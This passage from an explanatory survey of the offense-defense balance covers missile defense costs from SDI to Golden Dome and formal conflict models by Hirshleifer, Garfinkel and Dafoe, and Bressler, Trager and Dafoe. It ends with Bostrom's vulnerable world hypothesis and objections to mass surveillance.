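Supporters of a transition replied that the two sides could phase in defenses by agreement. Both sides would cut their missiles first and then add interceptors at an agreed pace, so that neither ever had defenses strong enough to absorb the other's retaliation. An agreement would also ease the cost problem, because a state that had accepted a limit on its missiles couldn't respond to each new interceptor with another warhead.

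US officials never settled how to get there. A week after Nitze's speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam said in a private note, since published by the Office of the Historian, that the central problem would be reconciling SDI with deep cuts in missiles, because the Soviets insisted they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead. When Reagan offered to share the technology at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share milking machines. The summit broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

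Rivals who trusted each other enough to manage a transition to defense dominance could probably cut their weapons without missile defenses. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts in 1991 with no shield in place. A small shield might still be useful after deep cuts, in case a state had hidden a few missiles.

### Golden Dome

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and for the next two decades it officially aimed its defenses at small attacks from countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. The order calls for interceptors in orbit, much like Brilliant Pebbles.

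Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, now expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and the government has not published its design.

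Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 percent of the budget office's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that 7,800 of them could engage only ten missiles launched at about the same time. The office allows two shots at each missile, so only one in 390 interceptors would be within reach. At $22 million apiece, the 780 interceptors needed for each missile in the attack would cost about $17 billion, and they would need replacing every five years. Cheaper rockets would not help much, because launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost.

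The American Physical Society panel reached a similar result for a salvo of ten North Korean missiles. It estimated that North Korea could add another missile for about $20 million and that the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much in response. The panel accepted that commercial methods could cut the cost of orbiting interceptors by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of about 100 to 1.

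Lair and colleagues chose assumptions that favor the defender, including a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider unrealistically low. In one of their cases, stopping the missiles in a single Chinese field of 110 silos takes 27,319 interceptors and $118 billion, or about $1.1 billion per missile. Even if each new missile and its silo cost $200 million, China would spend less adding missiles than the defender would spend stopping them. Orbiting interceptors fail Nitze's cost test by a wide margin in all three estimates. The calculations apply to missiles launched together from one region, since other satellites could reach missiles launched from elsewhere.

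Guetlein has since described a narrower aim. In September 2026, he said the first stage would deter a limited attack by a rogue nation or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders) (El Cronista, *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*). He has also conceded that interceptors in orbit may cost too much to build (Defense One, 2026).

A limited shield is easier to justify than a complete one because it addresses some dangers that deterrence does not. It might stop a missile launched by accident, and it could force a government that hopes to threaten others with one or two missiles to fire many more. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that a shield can give leaders more time and options in a crisis.

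Even these tasks are difficult. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* points out that a single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, and that one Russian submarine acting without orders could launch about 100. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seventy years without demonstrating that any system could stop even one long-range missile under realistic conditions. The article also notes that some experts want a limited shield to handle "a ragged retaliation", the weakened response an enemy could manage after an American first strike. Russia and China have most reason to fear this use.

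In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the American plan deeply destabilizing and objected to its provision for destroying missiles before launch. The Congressional Budget Office expects that they could already overwhelm the system it priced, but that they might build more missiles anyway to be sure. Russia has developed the Sarmat, a heavy missile that can approach the United States over the South Pole. It has also developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which would both avoid a shield against ballistic missiles. President Putin has presented several of these weapons as answers to American defenses. China has built hundreds of new silos and reportedly tested a gliding weapon that travels partly in orbit. American missile defense is unlikely to be the only cause of China's buildup, since China also has reason to worry that accurate American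 missiles could destroy a small force on the ground.

Soviet scientists planned for much of this in the 1980s in what they called an "asymmetric response". They proposed to defeat SDI with more warheads, faster-burning missiles and anti-satellite weapons instead of building their own shield, and Chinese officials have reportedly said they would do the same. Lair and colleagues think changes to the missiles themselves would do little harm to stability, but they worry more about attacks on satellites. Russia has deployed lasers that can blind satellite sensors, and American officials say it is developing a nuclear weapon for low Earth orbit. One such explosion could damage every satellite in its line of sight immediately and many others later through radiation, so a single weapon might disable thousands of interceptors.

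## Mathematical models of attack and defense since 1995

The size of a conflict can matter even when the ratio of spending stays the same. If a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming warhead and 1% of warheads still get through, about one lands in an attack of 100 and about ten land in an attack of 1,000. The larger attack does ten times the damage, even though the defender has also bought ten times as many interceptors.

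Economists and political scientists study conflict with models that relate its result to the effort each side puts in. Some of these models concern whether rivals can coexist without a ruler, and others whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides spend more.

### Effectiveness and decisiveness

Many of these models start from a contest success function. In a common version, the attacker wins with probability

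*kA*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*kA*<sup>*m*</sup> + *D*<sup>*m*</sup>)

where *A* is the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, in money, soldiers or hours of work. The number *k* is the attacker's relative effectiveness, so a value below 1 favors defense. The number *m* is the decisiveness of effort, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. If *k* is 1 and the attacker makes twice the defender's effort, it has a 59 percent chance of winning when *m* is 0.5, 67 percent when *m* is 1, and 97 percent when *m* is 5.

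The attacker reaches even odds when *A*/*D* equals *k*<sup>−1/*m*</sup>. With *k* = 0.1, it needs 10 times the defender's effort if *m* = 1, but only about 3.2 times if *m* = 2. The table shows the attacker's chance of winning with *k* fixed at 0.1:

| Attacker's effort compared with the defender's | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Equal | 9% | 9% | 9% |
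| 10 times | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 times | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

High decisiveness is dangerous for a defender with a much richer enemy, because it lets the enemy's wealth overcome a large defensive advantage. Low decisiveness protects against rich enemies but gives weak ones some chance of success, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds grows with their number.

The result partly depends on where *k* appears in the formula. If a modeler multiplies *A* by *k* before raising the product to the power *m*, the attacker needs ten times the defender's effort for even odds at every value of *m*. A "ten to one" defensive advantage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it appears in the formula.

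### When rivals can coexist without a ruler

The economist Jack Hirshleifer used a model of this kind in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). He defined anarchy as a system whose members can seize and defend resources with no authority above them, which describes states, many animals and perhaps future civilizations. He found that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if each member's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. According to Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006), anarchy in Hirshleifer's model breaks down when decisiveness exceeds one.

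A simplified version shows why one is the threshold. Two rivals repeatedly fight over a fixed stock of resources. Both spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting and the rest on production. After each round, the ratio of their resources equals the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to the power *m*.

Suppose one rival starts with 10 percent more than the other. If *m* is 0.5, its lead shrinks to about 5 percent after one round and 2 percent after two, and the rivals approach equality. If *m* is 2, its lead grows to 21 percent, then 46 percent, and after five rounds it has 21 times as much as its rival. Each gain makes the next one larger, until one rival holds nearly everything. If *m* is exactly 1, the lead stays at 10 percent.

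The income condition matters because rivals can ruin themselves without either one winning. If two equal rivals each choose the level of fighting that maximizes their own long-run production, each devotes *m*/(2 − *m*) of its resources to fighting, which is a third when *m* is 0.5 and 82 percent when *m* is 0.9. Suppose they split 100 units of resources equally and each must produce 10 to survive. Each produces 33 when *m* is 0.5, so both survive, but only 9 when *m* is 0.9, so the system fails even though decisiveness is below one.

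Adding rivals makes survival harder. With *N* equal rivals, the fraction of its resources that each devotes to fighting rises to *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*), and each starts with a smaller share of the total. Ten rivals with *m* = 0.5 would devote 47 percent to fighting and produce about 5 units each, half of what they need.

According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can break down into hierarchy, with someone in control, or into what he called "amorphy", a formless condition without settled holdings. High decisiveness leads toward hierarchy because one rival gains the means to dominate the rest.

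These conditions are less firm when the rivals are groups instead of single decision-makers. Hausken lets each member of a group choose how much to fight. A member who fights bears the burden alone but shares the gains, so it has a reason to leave the fighting to others. In his model, fighting and production can coexist stably even when decisiveness is above one and each member has a strict income requirement. High decisiveness still makes the balance easier to upset, but it no longer causes a sudden collapse.

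The simplified version also gives no advantage to a rival defending what it already holds. Such an advantage could stop a small lead from growing. With *k* = 0.1 and *m* = 2, a rival with 10 percent more forces has only an 11 percent chance of winning an attack, compared with 55 percent when *k* = 1. Rivals could therefore coexist despite high decisiveness if defense had a large enough advantage and no rival grew several times stronger than the others.

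### What happens when both sides spend more

The formula above depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. If both sides double their effort, the extra factor of 2<sup>*m*</sup> cancels out and the attacker's chance of success stays the same. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 example contains the same assumption. If $3 million is just enough to defeat $1 million of defense, $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million.

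Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption because a defense can be worth much more when it is complete. A wall along half a border does little good if invaders can go around it, but doubling its length might cover the whole border and make it far more than twice as useful.

"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the attacker's expected success as a general contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), where *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's investments. It then calculates how expected success changes as both investments grow in a fixed ratio. The balance shows offensive scaling if expected success rises, defensive scaling if it falls, and offensive-then-defensive scaling if it first rises and later falls.

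Their model of a ground invasion has *N* points along a border where an attacker might try to break through. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points. Only so many soldiers and vehicles can usefully fight in one place before they get in each other's way, and it is convenient to count forces in units of that maximum. The attacker must also outnumber the defenders at a point by more than *B* to 1 to break through there. If the attacker has enough forces to fill a whole number of points, the force that gets through is

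*A* × (1 − *B* × *D*/*N*)

or zero once the bracket reaches zero.

Their second model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users of a program don't know about. A program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. Attacker and defender search independently, so the defender has missed a fraction 1 − *D*/*N* of the flaws the attacker finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is therefore, on average,

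*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

This is the invasion formula with *B* = 1. The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustrative values of ten points on the border, a required advantage of 2 to 1, and ten flaws in the program:

| Effort by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
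| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the attacker benefits from gaps in the defender's coverage, but at high levels few gaps remain. In the invasion model, a defender with five units has half a unit at each point. To break through at any of them, an attacker would need more than one unit, which is more than can usefully fight there, so in this model even an army of unlimited size would fail.

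The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort also changes without any new technology. To expect to find one secret flaw, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort when the defender uses 1, but only 2 units when the defender uses 5. The ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.4, so attack takes less effort relative to defense. When the defender uses 9 units, the attacker needs 10, and if the defender uses more than 9, the attacker cannot expect to find even one.

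Attackers have an early advantage only when success is measured as a total. The share of the attacker's army that gets through falls from the start, dropping from 80 percent at one unit of effort to 60 percent at two. Each hour the attacker spends searching for flaws also becomes less productive as the defender searches more. The total is the right measure for a victim concerned about damage, but an attacker deciding whether its effort is worthwhile may care more about the return per unit of effort.

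Military analysts had found a similar pattern before. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain density of troops to hold a front, and that an attacker can concentrate on the gaps if the density is lower. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also implies that increases in force size help the attacker at first and the defender later.

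Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops along the coast. Even so, the Allies struggled ashore, and Sword Beach became congested. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible landing site more easily, but the Allies could not have fitted many more troops onto the same beaches. The example doesn't test the model, since nobody can observe the larger battle.

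The main dispute about software is how often two searchers find the same flaw. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so finding and fixing them does little to stop attacks. A 2017 RAND study supported him on rediscovery, though not conclusively. In the model, Rescorla is right when both sides have found only a small fraction of the flaws, but not when the defender has found almost all of them.

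### A program with ten flaws

The attacker may need only one flaw, so the chance of having at least one can matter more than the average number. In a simplified example, a program has 10 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *x*. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker then has a particular unpatched flaw with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and at least one with probability

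1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))<sup>10</sup>

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has an unpatched flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

The transition to safety comes late, because the attacker's chance of success stays above half until each side finds about 93 percent of the flaws. It comes even later for a larger program. With 100 flaws, each side would have to find 99.9 percent of them before the attacker's chance fell to 9.5 percent. If search tools improve steadily, software could therefore go through a long period in which attackers do well before defenders win.

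Several of the example's assumptions favor the defender, and the result can change sharply without them:

- **No new flaws.** Suppose both sides find 99 percent of the original flaws, and an update then adds five more, of which each side has so far found 20 percent. The attacker's chance rises from 9.5 to 62 percent. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.
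- **Immediate repair.** If the defender finds 99 percent of the flaws but has repaired only 90 percent of those it found, the attacker's chance is 68 percent.
- **Equal budgets.** If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws and the defender 50 percent, the attacker almost certainly has at least one. With the figures reversed, its chance falls to 40 percent.
- **Patchable targets.** Some devices no longer receive updates, so finding a flaw doesn't help their owners remove it. Better search then helps only the attacker.

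One of the model's assumptions instead favors the attacker, because automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searchers would. The defender would then repair more of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Evidence from real software has since grown, but researchers cannot determine from the model alone how close any program is to the point where defenders gain the advantage.

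### When to expect the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize both models by treating a target as a set of possible routes of attack, each of which either side can cover to some degree. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- A defender who fully covers a route can stop nearly any attack along it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
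- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a route with too little protection.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails along every route, but can succeed if it succeeds along one.

Full coverage is the hardest condition to meet. A border has a limited length, and a fixed program has a limited number of flaws, but if attackers can keep inventing new routes, more spending may never close them all. A civilization at technological maturity would have stopped discovering new kinds of attack, but it could still lack an affordable defense against one it already knew.

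Missile defense probably fails this condition, even when the target is a single warship. If each attacking missile has a chance *Q* of hitting an undefended ship, and each interceptor a chance *P* of destroying its target, the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>

If the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same, the number of hits grows in proportion to the size of the attack. The defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this, but the interceptors would begin to interfere with or destroy one another long before they were that dense. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that larger numbers of missiles on both sides probably always favor offense. The defender can still reduce the number of hits by raising the ratio or improving its interceptors.

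Drone swarms are a less certain case. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn, so they might eventually fill the surrounding airspace. If so, growth in swarm size would help attackers at first and defenders later. But guns or other weapons may be a better defense, and then the number of defensive drones would matter less.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Their general model also includes only one round of fighting, so it cannot represent reinforcements or repeated attacks. They suspect adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't examined this in depth. The limitation is serious for questions of survival, because a target may not last through the period when attackers have the advantage.

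Even with these limits, the model may help with forecasting. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, use Samuel Huntington's distinction between a new kind of weapon and a larger quantity of an existing one. For example, the dreadnought was a new kind of battleship, and Britain and Germany then raced to build more of them. New kinds of weapons are hard to assess in advance because armies learn how to use them through trial and error. The effects of quantity are more regular. Software is especially easy to increase in quantity because running another copy usually costs little.

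### Why a middling balance can be worst

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two equal states and finds that they fare worst under a moderate offensive advantage. An attacker's chance of winning follows the contest success function above with *m* = 1, where *k* measures the offensive advantage. The winner of a war permanently eliminates the loser, takes its territory and no longer needs an army.

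In an invented example, two states each have an income of 1 a year and spend 0.2 on arms. They share control of a disputed resource worth 0.5 a year, so in peace each gets 1 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05 a year. A state that wins a war keeps its income, gains territory worth 0.5 a year and the whole resource, and bears lasting war costs of 0.2 a year, so it gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.8 a year. If the states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, a state gains by attacking when its chance of winning is above 1.05/1.8, or about 58 percent.

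If each state must instead spend 0.5 on arms, peace is worth only 0.75 a year, and attacking is worthwhile at any chance of winning above 42 percent. With equal forces and *k* = 0.8, the attacker's chance is 44 percent. Arms spending has reduced the value of peace enough to make war worthwhile even though defense has the advantage.

In this situation, each state would rather wait for the other to attack, but would rather attack than remain at peace forever. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe call it "rope-a-dope", after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman tire himself out by punching. They compare it to the German plan at Verdun in 1916. General Erich von Falkenhayn hoped to take high ground near the city and let his artillery destroy the French troops who tried to retake it. The German advance went beyond the limits he had set, and the two sides suffered similar losses.

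When the states can choose how much to arm, their combined welfare is U-shaped as *k* rises. Welfare is high when defense is strong, but as offense strengthens, each state needs more arms to keep the peace and has less left to consume. Eventually no affordable army can deter an attack, and war follows.

Wars are most wasteful near the middle of the range, where neither attacker nor defender has much of an advantage. States arm most heavily for war there because extra arms do the most to raise their chance of winning. With equal forces and *k* = 1, a 1 percent increase in one state's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. With *k* = 10, the gain is only about 0.08 points, because attacking matters more than having the larger army.

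A greater offensive advantage also makes wars shorter. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe treat a war as a series of operations, each with a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The expected number of operations is (*k* + 1)/*k*, which is 2 when *k* = 1 and 1.1 when *k* = 10. At *k* = 0.1 it would be 11, but states rarely choose to fight such a war. Once offense has the advantage, further increases in *k* make war smaller and shorter, and the winner never has to spend on arms again. The total can therefore rise again, but it stays below the level possible with strong defense.

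Napoleon's campaigns fit the part of the argument about army size. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and Prussia in 1806 with 160,000, and reached Berlin in 19 days. Central Europe had good roads and enough food for his armies to live off the land. Russia was larger and poorer, and in 1812 he spent months preparing an army of 685,000, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. The campaigns also differed in other ways, including the defenders' strategy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the offensive advantage.

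Japan's history fits the model's account of unification. Warlords fought for more than a century in a country full of castles, until larger professional armies and siege cannon allowed a few leaders to conquer the rest. The long Edo peace followed the decisive battle of 1600. But in the model the winner has no one left to fight, and Japan still had neighbors. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had united the country by 1590 and had a huge idle army, which he sent to invade Korea two years later. That war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

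Bressler, Trager and Dafoe don't recommend conquest as a route to peace. They note that states can get the same savings by uniting voluntarily, and that a bad government is harder to remove when it controls more territory. Leaders have often started wars they expected to win quickly but that lasted for years.

### When an attack destroys the winner too

The right-hand side of the U depends on a winner surviving to enjoy the peace. In the example with heavy arms, two states at peace receive 1.5 a year between them, while after a war the victor receives 1.8 and the eliminated state nothing, so the total rises. If one successful attack destroys both sides, the total is zero from then on. Nobody is left to benefit if the attack is quicker or needs fewer resources, so a larger offensive advantage only makes the permanent loss easier to cause.

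The model by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe includes a "Pyrrhic victory condition", under which war costs the winner so much that peace is better than an attack that is certain to succeed. When the condition holds, no state attacks, however large the offensive advantage. In the example with light arms, it holds if the lasting cost of war is above 0.95 a year, almost a state's whole income. Nuclear weapons may create this condition if both sides can retaliate, and effective missile defenses could weaken it.

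An attack that would kill everyone easily meets the condition, so the model predicts peace in that case. But this prediction assumes that every attacker weighs the costs correctly and wants to survive. The model leaves out accidental nuclear war, as Bressler, Trager and Dafoe acknowledge. It also leaves out groups that want destruction for its own sake.

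## Weapons for small groups: the vulnerable world hypothesis since 2019

Some attackers want destruction for its own sake, or want it enough to die for it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had a nuclear weapon, partly because the materials are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a weapon that powerful were easy to make.

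Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery, and he couldn't have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed every physics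 department, but students would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated batteries and glass, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live without glass or electricity under harsh policing. In the pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb.

Nuclear bombs are expensive because of the material they require, not the energy they release. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity. Before 1933, nobody could have known how large an obstacle the material would be.

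The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
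- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe, but 15 percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

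### Four kinds of vulnerability

Small groups with terrible weapons are only one of the dangers Bostrom describes, and protection would not help equally against all of them:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Would cheap protection help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people able to attack | Yes, if it stops nearly every attack |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Powerful states with a reason to strike | Yes, and so would secure retaliation |
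| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | A great many people who each do slight damage | Only if it limits the accumulated damage |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Nobody on purpose | No, because nobody knows of the danger |

A technology's destructiveness and ease of use together determine whether it creates a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might escape destruction. But Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release. This is why pathogens are the leading real candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability.

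In his Type-2a example, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and nobody could detect a missile launch. Whichever superpower struck first would then have survived fairly well, and fear that the other side would strike first could have started the war.

To illustrate Type-0, he recalls two calculations by American weapons scientists. One group calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. Another predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. If the first calculation had contained a similar mistake and the atmosphere had been flammable, human history would have ended in 1945.

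### When protection would defeat the argument

Vulnerabilities can also close. The one in the easy-nukes story would close once people could affordably keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If affordable protection were always available in time, there would be no Type-1 vulnerability, and that part of the case for mass surveillance would fail.

Bostrom doubts that anyone can count on protective technology to keep up. A weapon may come first, and a civilization may not survive until the protection exists. Some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, may have no adequate protection to invent, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. Destructive technology might keep its advantage even at technological maturity. Bostrom supports differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones), but he doesn't think it can solve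 a lasting vulnerability. His argument holds if even one such weapon has no affordable defense.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that nearly every dangerous invention probably has an "antidote". Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could counter an engineered disease, for example, and people with easy nukes might use them to power vehicles that let everyone live far apart. He estimates that black balls make up at most about one in 500 million of all inventions. At that rate, the next 500 million inventions would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, so his case depends on the antidotes. He also reasons that if technological maturity is safe, something must have disarmed every dangerous technology by then. That is true, but Bostrom questions whether technological maturity is safe.

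Tabarrok adds that faster progress shortens the wait for protection against a new weapon. If protection arrives 20 years after the weapon, and the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year in between, the total risk is about 18 percent. Doubling the pace of progress would cut the wait to 10 years and the risk to about 10 percent, but only if factories and governments also deployed the protection twice as fast.

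### The arithmetic of many attackers

A defense can stop nearly every attack and still fail if enough people are able to try. Let *N* be the number of people able to carry out a devastating attack, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* the share of attempts that the defense stops. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *T* years is about

1 − *e*<sup>−*N* × *p* × (1 − *s*) × *T*</sup>

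All the numbers that follow are illustrative. With a million able people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, there is about one attempt a year. A defense that stops 99 percent of attempts leaves a 1 percent chance of success each year and a 63 percent chance over a century. With only a thousand able people, the chance over a century is about 0.1 percent. The table gives the chance over a century for other combinations:

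| People able to attack | Defense stops 99% | Defense stops 99.9% | Defense stops 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Restricting access and improving defense multiply each other's effect. If the number of people able to attack falls to a thousandth and the share of attempts that succeed falls to a tenth, the expected number of successful attacks falls by a factor of ten thousand. If a technology spreads from a million people to a billion, the share of attempts that succeed must fall to a thousandth of its previous level to keep the risk the same.

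The formula treats everyone capable of an attack alike, but someone who wants to attack has more reason than others to learn how. A rule that keeps 99.9 percent of people away from a technology might mostly exclude people who would never have misused it. Attempts also aren't independent in practice. After one city had been destroyed, everyone would know that such an attack was possible, and a method that got past the defense once could work again until someone fixed the weakness. But a failed attempt can also alert defenders before someone makes a better one.

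### Four routes to stability

Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and governing the world well enough to make states cooperate.

Bostrom counts a halt to all technological development as an existential catastrophe in itself, because so much would be lost. Narrower limits are more practical, and he suggests discouraging research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium and having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Such limits reduce *N* in the formula, but they do little good once the ingredients are in every household.

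Changing motives reduces *p*, but Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 to 10 percent. In the formula, halving *p* has a larger effect, lowering the century risk from 63 to 39 percent, because the formula assumes a known weapon while Bostrom is considering unknown ones. An unknown weapon might devastate civilization in the hands of one attacker, or it might take thousands. Suppose that 10,000 people would attack, and that the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers to 5,000 then prevents disaster only if the weapon needs more than 5,000 of them, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. By the same reasoning, halving the number of successful attacks does little against unknown weapons, and a defense has to cut them by factors of ten or a thousand.

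For this reason Bostrom puts most weight on policing and world governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behavior and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. He estimates it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Such a system could catch someone building a bomb at home, but it wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another, and Bostrom notes that stronger control over citizens has helped states fight bloodier wars. Addressing Type-2a vulnerabilities would require an authority able to make states disarm. Addressing some Type-1 vulnerabilities would require one too, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could expose everyone else.

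### Objections to surveillance and world government

In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong government without looking as hard for new dangers. He cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely but extreme scenarios can be used to argue for more government or for less, and nobody has a good way of weighing them against each other.

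Bostrom names several dangers of the remedy. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show a better way. He discusses these dangers only briefly because he considers them well known, and he does not say whether the remedy would be good overall.

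Tabarrok makes the sharper objection that a global surveillance state could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. States caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 percent of the world's population. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global surveillance state would first have to stay in power, and Tabarrok expects it to treat dissent as a threat. If 15 percent of humanity resisted and the state killed them, it would have devastated civilization by Bostrom's definition.

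Part of Bostrom's answer is to build safeguards into the system. Any use could require approval from several independent bodies, and officials could see only the information they needed, with names and faces removed. He admits he doesn't know how likely this is to work in practice. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is plausible, but it depends on a careful government building the system and on later governments keeping the safeguards.

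Others would rather wait to build the system until they can see a particular danger. Bostrom replies that there could be only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build. Seeing a danger also doesn't guarantee action. Both superpowers knew about the risk of nuclear war for decades yet achieved only limited disarmament, and countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. One compromise would be to build the system and leave it mostly switched off, though Bostrom concedes that this creates a "turnkey totalitarianism" that a later government could switch on.

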